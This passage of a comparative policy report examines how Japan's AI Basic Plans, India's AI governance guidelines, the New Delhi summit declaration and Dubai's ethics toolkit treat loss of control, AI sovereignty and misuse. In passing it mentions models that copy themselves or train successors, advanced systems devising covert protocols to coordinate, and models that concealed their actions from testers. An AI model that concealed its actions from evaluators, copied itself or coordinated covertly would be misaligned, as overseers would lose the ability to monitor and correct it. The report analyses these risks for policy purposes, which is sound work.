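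The Japanese text of the second plan supports this reading. It uses the same verb, 創る ("to create"), for AI that creates AI and in the slogan "Create AI", the heading under which ministries are to strengthen domestic development. Russia's 2019 strategy similarly listed automatic machine learning as something for Russian scientists to develop. TC260 asked instead, in a preface published two months after the Japanese plan, whether people would be able to foresee and control the acceleration.

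### Open "AI Sovereignty"

The second plan's idea of sovereignty has two parts. Strategic autonomy means that Japan can choose the AI it needs and keep it running, whatever a foreign company or government decides. Strategic indispensability means that other countries need Japanese products, such as semiconductors, materials or industrial equipment, so cutting Japan off would hurt them too. Japanese officials already used both terms in economic security policy. The first plan applied them to AI in one short sentence, and the second makes them the basis of a national goal.

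The word "open" distinguishes this goal from self-sufficiency, which is how the Russian decree defines technological sovereignty. Japan wants a division of labour with "like-minded countries", a diplomatic phrase for allies and partners, and wants different models to work together. Its rule is to avoid excessive dependence on any particular country or company. It seeks more autonomy in government, defence and critical infrastructure, extending to computing power, data platforms, models and applications.

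The English version contains a promise of "resilience against disruptions" in those fields. The Japanese term, 耐遮断性, is more specific and literally means resistance to being cut off.

The Japanese government calls GENAI, its own AI service available to 180,000 government employees, an embodiment of AI sovereignty because it doesn't rely too heavily on one supplier or one underlying model. Ministries are supposed to actively use Japanese models in GENAI, but the service doesn't have to be wholly Japanese. Japan would be sovereign in this sense if it could switch suppliers without much trouble.

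Most of this concern is about sovereignty, because it would disappear if the technology were Japanese. A small part would remain, because the concern also covers dependence on a single company, and a Japanese monopoly could also go bankrupt or raise its prices. That part is about having no alternative, not about machines that people can't control.

The plan's measures on cyber defence fit awkwardly with this goal. Under them, ministries are to search government systems for weaknesses with "highly capable frontier AI" and work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the June draft was written with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. China's minister of state security named the same model as a sign of growing cyber capabilities, but his government can hardly count on getting access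 to it, while Japan can at least request access as an American ally. Japan therefore expects to rely on foreign companies to counter its most urgent AI threat, and using several models reduces that dependence only if more than one company's model is good enough.

### The risks in the second plan

The second plan divides AI risks into technical, social and national security risks, and says that agents have made all three considerably more complex and serious.

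| Risk | Would it remain under Japanese ownership? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One malfunction sets off others and causes a large-scale failure | Yes | Safety |
| Nobody can tell who is responsible for what an agent did | Yes | Safety in a broad sense |
| AI changes or replaces people's jobs | Yes | Safety in a broad sense |
| People depend on AI so much that they stop thinking carefully | Yes | Safety in a broad sense |
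| Agents find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them | Yes, but the danger comes mainly from the attacker | Misuse |
| Japan depends too much on one country or company | Mostly not | Sovereignty |

The clearest safety concern is a chain of malfunctions among AI agents. For example, if a company's purchasing agent misreads a figure, its suppliers' agents may act on the mistake before anyone notices. This can happen without anyone attacking the system or any agent resisting its operators. Engineers already know how to put limits and circuit breakers between systems to address this.

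The label for cyberattacks is less certain. The Japanese text describes an agent that autonomously finds a weakness, works out an attack, carries it out and revises it. It doesn't specify who gave the agent its goal, so it could also cover a case that TC260 includes, in which an agent with a legitimate task attacks a system on its own initiative. But the measures that follow are about people who "maliciously use AI", so misuse is the better label.

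The Japanese text of the first plan includes "employment and economic insecurity" (雇用・経済不安) among the social risks, but the English version omits it from the list of risks. Readers of the English translations could therefore easily think that Japan first recognized the risk to employment in 2026.

### The remedies and the AI Safety Institute

The plan groups its remedies into changes to laws and guidelines, technical measures, and better management inside organisations. The technical measures are the most relevant to human control. The plan calls for standards that require developers to build control functions into the design of AI models, and for evaluators to then test the models against those standards. Including these functions at the design stage is sensible, because safeguards added after training are often easier to remove. But the plan doesn't specify what the functions should do,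 so the term would cover an off switch and might also cover a filter that blocks fake images. In fact, one of the measures that mentions AI control functions is about false information.

Much of this work falls to Japan's AI Safety Institute, or AISI, which the government set up in 2024. The second plan gives it several tasks:

- write guidelines for the safe development and use of AI, including agents
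- test frontier models, with the aim of deterring events that threaten national security
- collect and share information on weaknesses and incidents in other countries
- build up the ability to trace what AI systems do, check their guardrails and share information during a crisis

Ministries are also supposed to create a process for updating rules and guidelines based on AISI's test results. Without one, no regulator would have to act on worrying results. But AISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and the AI law sets no fines for developers who ignore official advice. The government relies on voluntary efforts by business, although it also promises to keep reviewing the law.

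AISI's size is another weakness. The first plan called for doubling its staff immediately and gave as a benchmark Britain's AI Security Institute, with about 200 people and an initial budget of around £100 million. Doubling might still leave AISI well short of that. The second plan calls for more technical staff but drops the target and the benchmark and gives no budget. A footnote does project public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 of 23.1 trillion yen in AI for particular industries, 10.5 trillion yen in "physical AI", mainly robots, and 68 trillion yen in the related semiconductors.

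Another footnote describes three ideas of human responsibility. A person "in the loop" takes part directly in the AI's task, while a person "on the loop" designs and monitors the process but leaves the task to the AI. A person "in the lead" controls AI as a tool and keeps the initiative in decisions. The footnote presents these as ideas under discussion and doesn't recommend one. The difference matters in practice because someone who only monitors a hundred fast agents may learn of a bad decision after the agents have carried it out.

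### A search for AGI and loss of control

The Japanese texts of both plans, in the versions that officials put to the AI headquarters just before the Cabinet decisions, contain none of these terms:

| Term searched for | Meaning | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Artificial general intelligence | None | None |
| 汎用人工知能 | Artificial general intelligence | None | None |
| 超知能 | Superintelligence | None | None |
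| 制御不能 | Out of control | None | None |

The English translations of the adopted plans don't contain the equivalent English terms either. Shorter Japanese search terms produce misleading results. 汎用 ("general-purpose") appears in the second plan, in a footnote about staff who can offer a workplace something better than generic AI products. 制御 ("control") appears in phrases such as "control functions" and "control and management", but never in a sentence about people losing control.

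The omission matters because the second plan has a full section on governance, including a list intended to cover the risks of agentic AI. But the omission doesn't show that every Japanese official ignores the subject. The AI headquarters adopted separate guidelines on the proper development and use of AI four days before the first plan, and AISI writes its own technical guidance.

### What changed between the June draft and the final text

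The government published a draft of the second plan on 19 June 2026. Four days later the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained that the public had less than a week to comment and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the consultation on the December guidelines. The short deadline left researchers very little time to argue that the government should add loss of control to its list of risks.

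Most of the substantial changes between the June draft and the final text concern sovereignty. The English version of the draft, the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), doesn't include "models" among the things in which government, defence and infrastructure need more autonomy, but the final text does. The final text also calls for autonomy across the whole AI ecosystem "from minerals to software", and suggests that organisations manage several models at once so that they can keep operating. It adds the unauthorised use of people's voices to the risks, while the list of technical, social and security risks from agents is unchanged.

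The Japanese name for agentic AI also changed, from 自律行動型ＡＩ ("autonomously acting AI") in the June draft to エージェント型ＡＩ ("agent-type AI") in the final text. The new name is closer to the international term, but an ordinary reader can no longer tell from it that the system acts on its own. The definition stayed the same, so the new name was probably chosen because it is more familiar.

The June translation renders 高性能ＡＩ as "high-performance AI", while the July translation uses "highly capable frontier AI" for the same term. English readers may mistakenly see this as a new focus on the most dangerous models. Similarly, 反転攻勢 ("counter-offensive") appears in both plans, but the English changes from "strategic offensive" in the first to the gentler "recovery push" in the second.

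### The principles of 2017 and 2019

Japanese officials wrote about controllability before they wrote about sovereignty. At a G7 meeting in Takamatsu in April 2016, the communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that member countries discuss common principles for AI research. She was later prime minister when the Cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan. In July 2017 an expert conference under the communications ministry published draft AI research and development guidelines for international discussion. The voluntary guidelines contained nine principles, one of which asks developers to pay attention to whether people can control their AI systems.

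According to the explanation of this principle, developers should assess the risks before anyone uses the system in society, for example by experimenting in a closed laboratory or sandbox. They should also consider whether people, or other trustworthy AI systems, can supervise the system effectively and take countermeasures such as shutting it down, disconnecting it from networks or repairing it. The guidelines define AI software partly by its ability to change its own outputs or programs as it learns, which helps explain why the experts thought a test before release might not be enough.

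Under the ownership test this is a plain safety concern, and it's more specific than anything about shutdown in the two Basic Plans, even though the systems of 2017 were far less capable. But the wording is weak. Developers should "pay attention" to control and try to test it, as far as their technology allows, and they could do both and still release a system that nobody can reliably stop.

The government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. They apply to society as a whole and state that people should decide for themselves how to use AI and should have the education to do so. Other principles cover privacy, security, fair competition, fairness and innovation. Controllability no longer has its own principle.

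The sovereignty concern in the 2026 plan, however, already appears in these principles. The security principle warns against relying on one AI system or a few. The fair competition principle warns that a country where AI resources are concentrated should not use its dominance to collect data unfairly or infringe the sovereignty of others. The Basic Plans added that Japan should in turn make itself indispensable to other countries.

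Both Basic Plans name the 2019 principles as the ideal behind their policy, and neither mentions the 2017 guidelines. The second plan tells ministries to reconsider what form the 2019 principles should take in a society built around AI, and the government could use that review to restore controllability.

### The Hiroshima Process code of conduct

G7 leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and on 30 October they adopted a voluntary international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The first of its eleven actions is to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before its release. The risks it lists as deserving attention include models that make copies of themselves, or "self-replicate", or that train other models.

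This is the strongest official text on loss of control that Japan has helped to produce. A copy of a model may keep running after operators shut down the original, and a model that trains others could pass on an unnoticed flaw. The code doesn't explain these risks or mention AGI or recursive self-improvement. But it does cover models training other models, which is much the same activity that Japan's second plan welcomes as "AI creating AI".

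The other entries make the omission at home easier to see, because most of them have a counterpart in the Basic Plans.

| Risk in the Hiroshima code | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No | Yes, as terrorism |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Harm to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure | Hardly | Partly, through cyberattacks and large-scale failures |
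| Models that copy themselves or train other models | No | Not as a risk |
| Bias, discrimination and loss of privacy | Yes | Partly, as questions of fairness and rights |
| Threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation | Partly, as false information | Partly, as false information |
| A chain reaction that affects a whole city, community or field of activity | No | Yes, as a chain of malfunctions |

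The second plan, which came within seven months of the first, is much closer to the code. It adds weapons of mass destruction and chain reactions to the list of risks, so self-copying is the only risk in the code that neither plan lists.

In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire that companies can use to report how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu. The questionnaire asks in general terms how an organisation classifies, tests and reduces risks. It doesn't require a result for each risk in the code, so a company can complete it without saying whether its models could copy themselves. The OECD doesn't test the models to check the answers.

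The reports are still useful because they let outsiders compare companies' public commitments. They are better evidence of how a company organises its safety work than of how its models behave. The range of participants is also a difficulty, because a laboratory that trains frontier models has good reason to test for self-copying, but a telecoms company that adapts smaller models for customer service may have nothing to report about it.

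### The ruling party's white paper

The Liberal Democratic Party, which leads the government, looks further ahead than the Cabinet does. Its digital policy body published a white paper in April 2026, three months before the second Basic Plan. The Japanese summary, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), uses both "AGI" and the Japanese term for it near the beginning. It credits Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, with giving the world the word AGI, and quotes him telling a party hearing that the present changes are only the prologue to an enormous transformation of human society.

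The party uses this as an argument for moving faster. It wants Japan to make it a national goal to redesign industry, government, security and daily life around AI. Its openness about AGI doesn't by itself show concern about safety, because a politician who takes AGI seriously can conclude that the country has to develop it early.

Several of the Liberal Democratic Party's ideas resemble those in the Cabinet's second plan. The full English edition of the party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) has a section called "From 'Sovereign AI' to 'AI Sovereignty'" and another on what only humans can do, and the plan takes up both themes. In its English overview, the party describes AI as turning from a tool into "an actor that carries out tasks", which is very close to the plan's opening. The plan does not take up the term AGI. The white paper has no legal force, so ministries can borrow its useful parts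 and ignore the rest.

### Why the risk appears abroad and not at home

The omission can't be due to ignorance, because officials had a principle on controllability in 2017, Japan chaired the talks that produced the code in 2023, and the ruling party was using the term AGI in the spring of 2026.

Part of the explanation is probably that the wording came from the United States. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading American AI companies, which included testing whether models can make copies of themselves or "self-replicate". The G7 code used nearly the same wording three months later and added the training of other models. Japan, as chair, wanted a text that everyone would accept. It gave up nothing by keeping an item that the White House and the largest developers had already approved, and American companies would do most of the testing.

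The two texts also have different readers. The code addresses organisations that build the most advanced systems, while the AI law calls for a Cabinet plan to promote research and use. This is only a partial explanation, because the plan does list risks and its drafters want Japan to develop more of its own models.

Officials probably didn't leave the subject out mainly to avoid frightening people, since the second plan mentions terrorism with weapons of mass destruction and agents that attack computer systems by themselves. That more cynical explanation does have some support in the first plan, which aimed to calm the public so that more people would try AI.

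The plan's layout suggests an administrative reason for the omission, which may be the best explanation. Each measure needs a ministry to carry it out. The police deal with terrorism, the labour ministry studies employment, and the Cabinet Secretariat coordinates cyber defence. None of them is responsible for models that copy themselves or train successors. The closest fit is AISI, which is already responsible for testing frontier models for threats to national security. The Cabinet intends to revise the plan every year for the foreseeable future, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026), so it could add self-copying to AISI's tests in 2027 by inserting one sentence.

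## India: loss of control as one risk among several

India's main AI policy document, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, lists loss of control as the fifth of six risks of AI, while neither of Japan's Basic Plans lists it. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote the guidelines for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which released them on 5 November 2025. They are advice to ministries, regulators and companies and create no new legal duties.

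The 63-page document does not mention AGI, superintelligence or self-improving AI. The committee comes closest in its introduction, where it notes that some experts "speculate" that AI will outperform people in communication, research and creative work within a decade. It asks what this would mean for governance but does not answer directly.

### The six risks

The committee took its risk categories from existing literature, citing a Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper that one of its members, Amlan Mohanty, had co-written.

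| Risk | The committee's examples | Would it remain under Indian ownership? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data | Yes, but the danger comes from people | Misuse |
| Bias and discrimination | A hiring decision based on inaccurate data | Yes | Safety in a broad sense |
| Transparency failures | A developer uses personal data without consent | Yes | Neither |
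| Systemic risks | Market concentration or geopolitical instability disrupts supply | Mostly not | Sovereignty |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | Yes | Safety |
| National security | Disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons | Yes, but the danger comes mainly from attackers | Misuse |

The ten-point overview near the front of the Guidelines names every risk except the fifth, loss of control. The preface by Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, also omits it, though it mentions deepfakes, misinformation, bias and threats to national security.

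### What the committee means by loss of control

The glossary defines 28 terms but not loss of control. The committee describes loss of control by its effect, disruption of public order and safety, and by its cause, AI systems' ability to "evolve in ways that are difficult to fully predict". This wording could cover both a faulty traffic system and a model that resists shutdown.

The remedy for loss of control takes up about half a page, compared with a full page on copyright. The committee wants people to be able to review, override or supplement an AI system's outputs at critical decision points, before the outputs cause harm. It accepts that this fails when a system is too fast for people to follow, as in high-speed share trading, and suggests circuit breakers, automated checks and built-in limits for those cases. It says critical sectors should also have regular monitoring and testing,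 audit trails and reporting procedures.

Circuit breakers work well on a stock exchange because they stop trading when prices fall too far, and a fall in prices is easy to measure. There is no equally obvious number to monitor when a model gradually acquires permissions it shouldn't have.

The glossary also weakens the remedy by defining a "human in the loop" as human expertise that improves a system's performance and reliability, particularly during training and deployment. A company could satisfy that definition by hiring people to correct training data, without giving anyone the power to override the finished system.

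The committee's passage on loss of control cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on how to prepare for such emergencies. But nearly all of the committee's own measures aim to prevent or detect loss of control, and it has no plan for what officials should do once a system is out of control.

The committee's most forward-looking warning is in a different chapter, on foresight. It writes that advanced AI systems may create covert protocols for communicating with each other, or collaborate in ways that spread disinformation and cause "disruptive loss of control". Covert coordination is harder to detect than the problem described in Japan's second plan, where AI agents pass on each other's mistakes, because each system may appear to work normally.

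### "As far as possible"

One of the committee's seven principles, or *sutras*, is "People First", under which humans should "as far as possible" have final control over AI systems. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary under the same title, changes this to "meaningful control" that humans retain "wherever possible". This is vaguer than final control, which suggests that a person makes the final decision. A ministry could argue that a supervisor who sees a weekly report has meaningful control.

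Both versions leave open who decides what is possible. The principle is fairly strict if only technical limits count, because a developer would have to show that human control can't be achieved, but much looser if cost and convenience count too. The phrase "where reasonably applicable" in Russia's ethics code has the same problem. The trading example suggests the committee was thinking of technical limits, but those limits matter most for the systems that are hardest to supervise. As AI gets faster and more capable, more systems could qualify for the exception.

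Another *sutra*, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when all else is equal. All else would not be equal if there were a serious risk of losing control, so the two principles can be reconciled. But regulators are also told to prioritise "real and present harm", and the committee wants India's risk framework to be based on empirical evidence of harm. China's CAICT ranked loss of control low for similar reasons, and waiting for evidence has the same drawback in India.

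### Voluntary rules and three new bodies

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law, given its assessment of the risks at the time. It preferred voluntary codes, standards and audits, with incentives such as government certificates, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes. Regulators could make some of these measures compulsory as the industry matures. The committee cited the G7's Hiroshima code as an example of a voluntary commitment. That code covers the risk of models copying themselves, which the committee did not mention.

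India generally aims to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Like Russia's ethics code, this approach does not cover AI that improves itself inside a laboratory before anyone uses it.

The committee divides the work of oversight among three bodies:

- The AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it, and the suggested members include the home and foreign ministries, the central bank and the telecoms regulator.
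- The Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on new AI capabilities, risks and gaps in the rules.
- The AI Safety Institute would test systems, draft standards, train officials and represent India in the international network of such institutes.

If the institute found a dangerous capability, it could warn the Governance Group, which could issue guidelines or propose changes to the law. Existing regulators would then enforce the rules in their own sectors. The committee does not give any of the three bodies the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

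The institute's tasks also mostly concern subjects other than loss of control. Its forecasting is supposed to cover online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition, and the tools it promotes are for reducing bias, testing fairness and explaining decisions. It could test for loss of control under its general mandate to test AI for risks, if it has the staff and someone asks it to.

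The recommendation on loss of control is firmer than most of the document, because it uses the word "require" for human oversight and other safeguards, especially in critical infrastructure. But the action plan that follows has no corresponding item, and the practical guidelines for industry don't mention human override.

A planned national database of AI incidents could give regulators early warning of loss of control, depending on what counts as an incident. The committee's main text cites an OECD definition under which an incident must lead to harm, while its glossary includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. Regulators would need to know if a model broke out of a test environment without damaging anything, but this would count as an incident only under the glossary's definition.

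### From the 2018 strategy to the final text

Indian officials were using the terms of advanced AI long before 2025. In June 2018, NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a national strategy that distinguished narrow AI from general AI, which can handle a wide range of tasks. The strategy described superintelligence as the point at which general AI surpasses human intelligence, "if it ever does". It also used "strong AI" to mean a machine with a conscious mind, whereas Russian officials use the term differently. These definitions were background to a policy about healthcare, farming, education, cities and transport.

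NITI Aayog followed this with two papers on responsible AI in 2021. The February paper set out seven principles, including safety and reliability, and the August paper covered how to put them into practice. The February paper dealt only with narrow AI and explicitly excluded general AI. Unlike silence, this exclusion shows that NITI Aayog had considered general AI and decided to leave it for later.

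A draft governance report followed in January 2025. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, the consultation closed on 27 February, a month after the original deadline, and the ministry received more than 2,500 submissions. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2025) called the final text "significantly changed".

| Subject | Draft, January 2025 | Final text, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
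| Principles | Drawn largely from the OECD's | Seven *sutras* adapted from a central bank committee |
| Main problems | Deepfakes, cybersecurity, intellectual property and bias | Six categories of risk, including loss of control |
| Coordination | A permanent committee of ministries | A permanent AI Governance Group with expert advisers |
| Innovation and caution | A balance between the two | Innovation has priority when all else is equal |
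| AI Safety Institute | MeitY was still considering one | The main body for guiding safe AI |

Lexplosion's *MeitY invites public comments on AI Governance Guidelines* lists the four problems in the draft's gap analysis, none of which is loss of control. The final text therefore gives the risk more prominence. It also makes the preference for innovation more explicit. The draft already called for human oversight where appropriate, and it had a separate principle on privacy and security, which the final text's seven *sutras* lack.

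Ravindran led both groups, and two other members of the earlier one, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, also worked on the final version, so new people don't explain the changes. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, noted that several of the draft's recommendations might depart from India's usual preference for looser regulation. The final text moved back toward that preference.

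### Domestic models and computing power

The government has put more money into addressing the sovereignty concern. In a foreword to the Guidelines, MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, calls it a critical challenge that only a few global players have the computing power, data and models for AI. The government is trying to address this through the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises all three.

By August 2025 the mission was offering Indian researchers and companies more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. It was also building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs for "sovereign and strategic applications". Four start-ups were developing sovereign models, and the state was covering up to 25% of their computing costs. The Press Information Bureau later gave a target of 100,000 GPUs and wrote that India wants to build "the full AI stack", meaning everything from chips to applications.

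Subsidised chips widen access, but India still depends on imports for the most advanced ones. Other official advice is more modest than the bureau's. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the government's Economic Survey published in January 2026, argues that India lacks the capital, energy and computing capacity to copy rich countries, and that pursuing scale for its own sake is neither efficient nor necessary. It recommends building AI for particular sectors. A contributor to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) compendium also advises against a "sovereignty moonshot", and says India should instead find bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as packaging and testing chips, and use its strength there to bargain. This is close to Japan's idea of indispensability.

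India also presents itself as a voice for countries with even less computing power, and makes the same case in BRICS and at the United Nations. In December 2025, Sood's office published a white paper on democratising access to AI infrastructure. The Guidelines present India's digital public infrastructure, such as shared identity and payment systems, as a cheaper way for poorer countries to adopt AI. Access and sovereignty can conflict for these countries, because a free foreign model improves access immediately but may make them more dependent on foreign technology.

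### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first held in the Global South. India organised it around seven themes, or *chakras*, of which only trustworthy AI had an obvious connection with safety. The others were skills, social empowerment, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

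The official text of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. They include India, China, Russia, Japan, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Britain. The count is 88 in Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) and 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, probably because some governments joined late.

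The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "control", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. The closest section, "Secure and Trusted AI", recognises the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and suitable policy. It also welcomes a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. Researchers could add tests for loss of control to that collection, but the declaration does not call for this. Nolan credits the declaration with ethical safeguards and transparency, though the words "ethical" and "transparency" do not appear in it.

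The omission predates any last-minute bargaining. A draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February 2026, more than a week before the summit's declaration, is nearly identical to it and also has no language on risk. The draft's cover page is marked "revised", so an earlier version may have been different.

India may have accepted a declaration with less content so that more countries would sign it. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris, but they signed the one in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech there. A text that described shared dangers would have raised the question of who should manage them. This explanation is an inference from the result, but it fits the American position.

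Indian and foreign AI companies made two separate voluntary commitments, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Nolan quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about loss of control, calling any commitments at all "a good sign". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was less satisfied, telling her that participants had discussed loss of control in the corridors with greater urgency than ever, but that it "didn't make it to the official outcome".

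The two concerns are easily mixed up. In one speech, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". He was worried that a foreign supplier might switch the AI off, but the phrase also sounds like a demand for a kill switch, which would address safety engineers' worry that nobody can switch it off.

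The summit was more productive commercially. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for secure chip supplies that already included Japan. India therefore seeks strategic autonomy partly through closer ties with the United States, which supplies much of its AI.

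### Ministers and Parliament in 2026

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Narendra Modi said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans. He sought to reassure them by saying that only humans hold the key to their shared future, but he attached no policy to the statement.

Official statements in 2026 have mostly been about regulation and present harms. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia Pacific region* reports that in December 2025 the government still preferred to rely on existing laws. On 9 July 2026, Krishnan said officials would consult interested groups and start drafting AI regulation. By October, Vaishnaw was saying it was time to regulate, and he promised a consultation paper within a month.

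He wanted the paper to focus on safety, but his remarks cited here do not address machines that people cannot control. He discusses deepfakes and cyberattacks in Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), which carries a news agency's account of his remarks, and he wanted industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with such risks. Later that month he said AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), and he separately warned of global turbulence from AI disruption and high debt.

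Parliament has also focused on misuse. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, a parliamentary committee recommended exploring a comprehensive law to prevent misuse of AI, and age limits on some platforms.

The ministry delayed the consultation paper and on 6 December attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. The immediate issue would then be misuse, since broken encryption mainly helps thieves and spies. Still, the delay is a sign that frontier models now affect the timetable of Indian regulation, which the 2025 committee had expected to rest largely on evidence of harm inside India.

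### Development and catastrophic risk

Many Indian policymakers and commentators see catastrophic risk as a priority of rich countries. India does not build the most capable models, so it can do little about how they behave. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) think wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for the country than a slowdown.

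The argument also rests on officials' limited attention. The Guidelines acknowledge that many officials lack the technical knowledge to assess the AI they buy, so time spent on hypothetical disasters leaves less for present harms. Some of these harms rarely come up in Western debates. For example, the committee wants to review the law against prenatal sex selection because people could misuse AI that reads medical scans to learn the sex of a foetus. Delaying AI would also do harm if the technology could bring better diagnosis to villages with few doctors.

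The reply is that poorer countries are the least able to absorb a failure. They have less money for repairs, fewer experts to find the fault, and often no backup system. India's own plans add to its exposure, because the committee recommends connecting AI to digital public infrastructure, including Aadhaar (the national identity system) and UPI (the instant payment network). A fault there could affect hundreds of millions of people at once. If the underlying model were foreign, Indian engineers might be unable to inspect or correct it.

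The Business Standard column *Ahimsa [non-violence] against extinction* (2026) argues that India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that AI executives may have selfish reasons for their warnings, but think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

A poor country is more vulnerable to a loss of control, but it is also more vulnerable to slow growth and bad healthcare, so vulnerability alone doesn't show which risk should come first. Much depends on how likely a loss of control is and whether India could do anything to prevent it. At home, the development argument is a reasonable case for spending most of the budget on access and present harms. These priorities also compete less with preventing a loss of control than they seem to, since incident reports, independent tests and working overrides help against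 both ordinary and extreme failures.

The argument is weaker as a defence of the New Delhi declaration. If India cannot control foreign laboratories by itself, international agreements are among its few ways to influence them. Adding a sentence about loss of control to the declaration would not have taken resources from clinics or schools, although the United States might have refused to sign it.

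## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: advanced AI as national ambition and as an ethical question

India's Economic Survey argued that the country lacks the capital, energy and computing power to copy the richest AI nations. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the capital and energy, and are buying the computing power from the United States. In the UAE, general AI comes up mainly in ethics principles, the boldest of which came from the city of Dubai. In Saudi Arabia, one state body has studied how to govern AGI and another has set a date for building it.

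### The Emirati strategy

The UAE launched its AI strategy in October 2017, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and appointed the world's first minister for AI the same year. It wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031. The *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031* has eight objectives. Its measures include ordinary tools of industrial policy, such as incentives for overseas companies, business support for Emirati ones, public training in AI and help for people who have to change jobs.

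The strategy lists the country's Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council under the objective of using AI in customer services. In the National Program for Artificial Intelligence's *AI Guide*, the council has a broader role. It oversees how society and the government use AI and proposes policies for an "AI-friendly ecosystem", so the same officials both supervise and promote the technology.

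*The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025), a comparison of Kuwait and the UAE, found that both national strategies repeatedly mention fairness, transparency and privacy but devote far more text to growth and innovation than to human agency. Neither strategy provides a way to enforce its ethical principles, such as a comprehensive AI law, compulsory audits, outside oversight boards or fines.

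### Dubai's clause on increasingly intelligent systems

In January 2019 the digital agency of Dubai, one of the seven emirates, published an "Ethical AI Toolkit" with principles, guidelines and a self-assessment tool. The agency, then called Smart Dubai and now Digital Dubai, had commercial as well as ethical reasons. It feared that companies would hold back research if they couldn't predict what the government would later forbid, and it wanted the public to trust AI more (Smart Dubai, 2019).

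The toolkit has four principles, called Ethics, Security, Humanity and Inclusiveness. Song (2023), in *Case study of the U4SSC Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities*, sets out their clauses. Three of them concern human control:

- Under Security, AI systems will be "safe, secure, and controllable by humans".
- Also under Security, they should not be able to "autonomously hurt, destroy or deceive humans".
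- Under Humanity, there should be a plan for "a future in which AI systems become increasingly intelligent".

The second clause is strict because it covers what a system is *able* to do. A developer would have to show that a model could not deceive anyone, which is much harder than showing that it has not done so yet. TC260's latest framework cites models that concealed their actions from testers, and those models would fail Dubai's standard. However, the word "autonomously" excludes systems that hurt people because somebody told them to, so the clause addresses safety and leaves misuse to other rules.

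Smart Dubai meant "increasingly intelligent" in the third clause to cover more than near-term chatbots. *Never trust, always verify* (2022), which tabulates AI principles from many countries, lists AGI and superintelligence among the subjects of the Humanity principle. In its detailed text under the clause, Smart Dubai calls for ways of governing both. It also wants developers to disclose any work on recursively self-improving AI, and the risk to be closely monitored and controlled.

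Dubai's text is an unusually early official statement on self-improvement. It came two years before Russia's ethics code and covers more, because it addresses development, while the Russian clause applies state control only to the use of strong AI. But it doesn't specify who should receive the disclosures or how much self-improvement a developer would have to report. Most companies already use software to tune other software, so without a threshold the rule could apply to nearly every developer or none.

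An article about Smart Dubai in Cities Today discusses whether researchers might one day become unable to understand and control a super-intelligent machine. According to the article, such technology is still too far away, and the discussion is mostly about ethics, morality and limitations. Smart Dubai's practical work had the same priorities.

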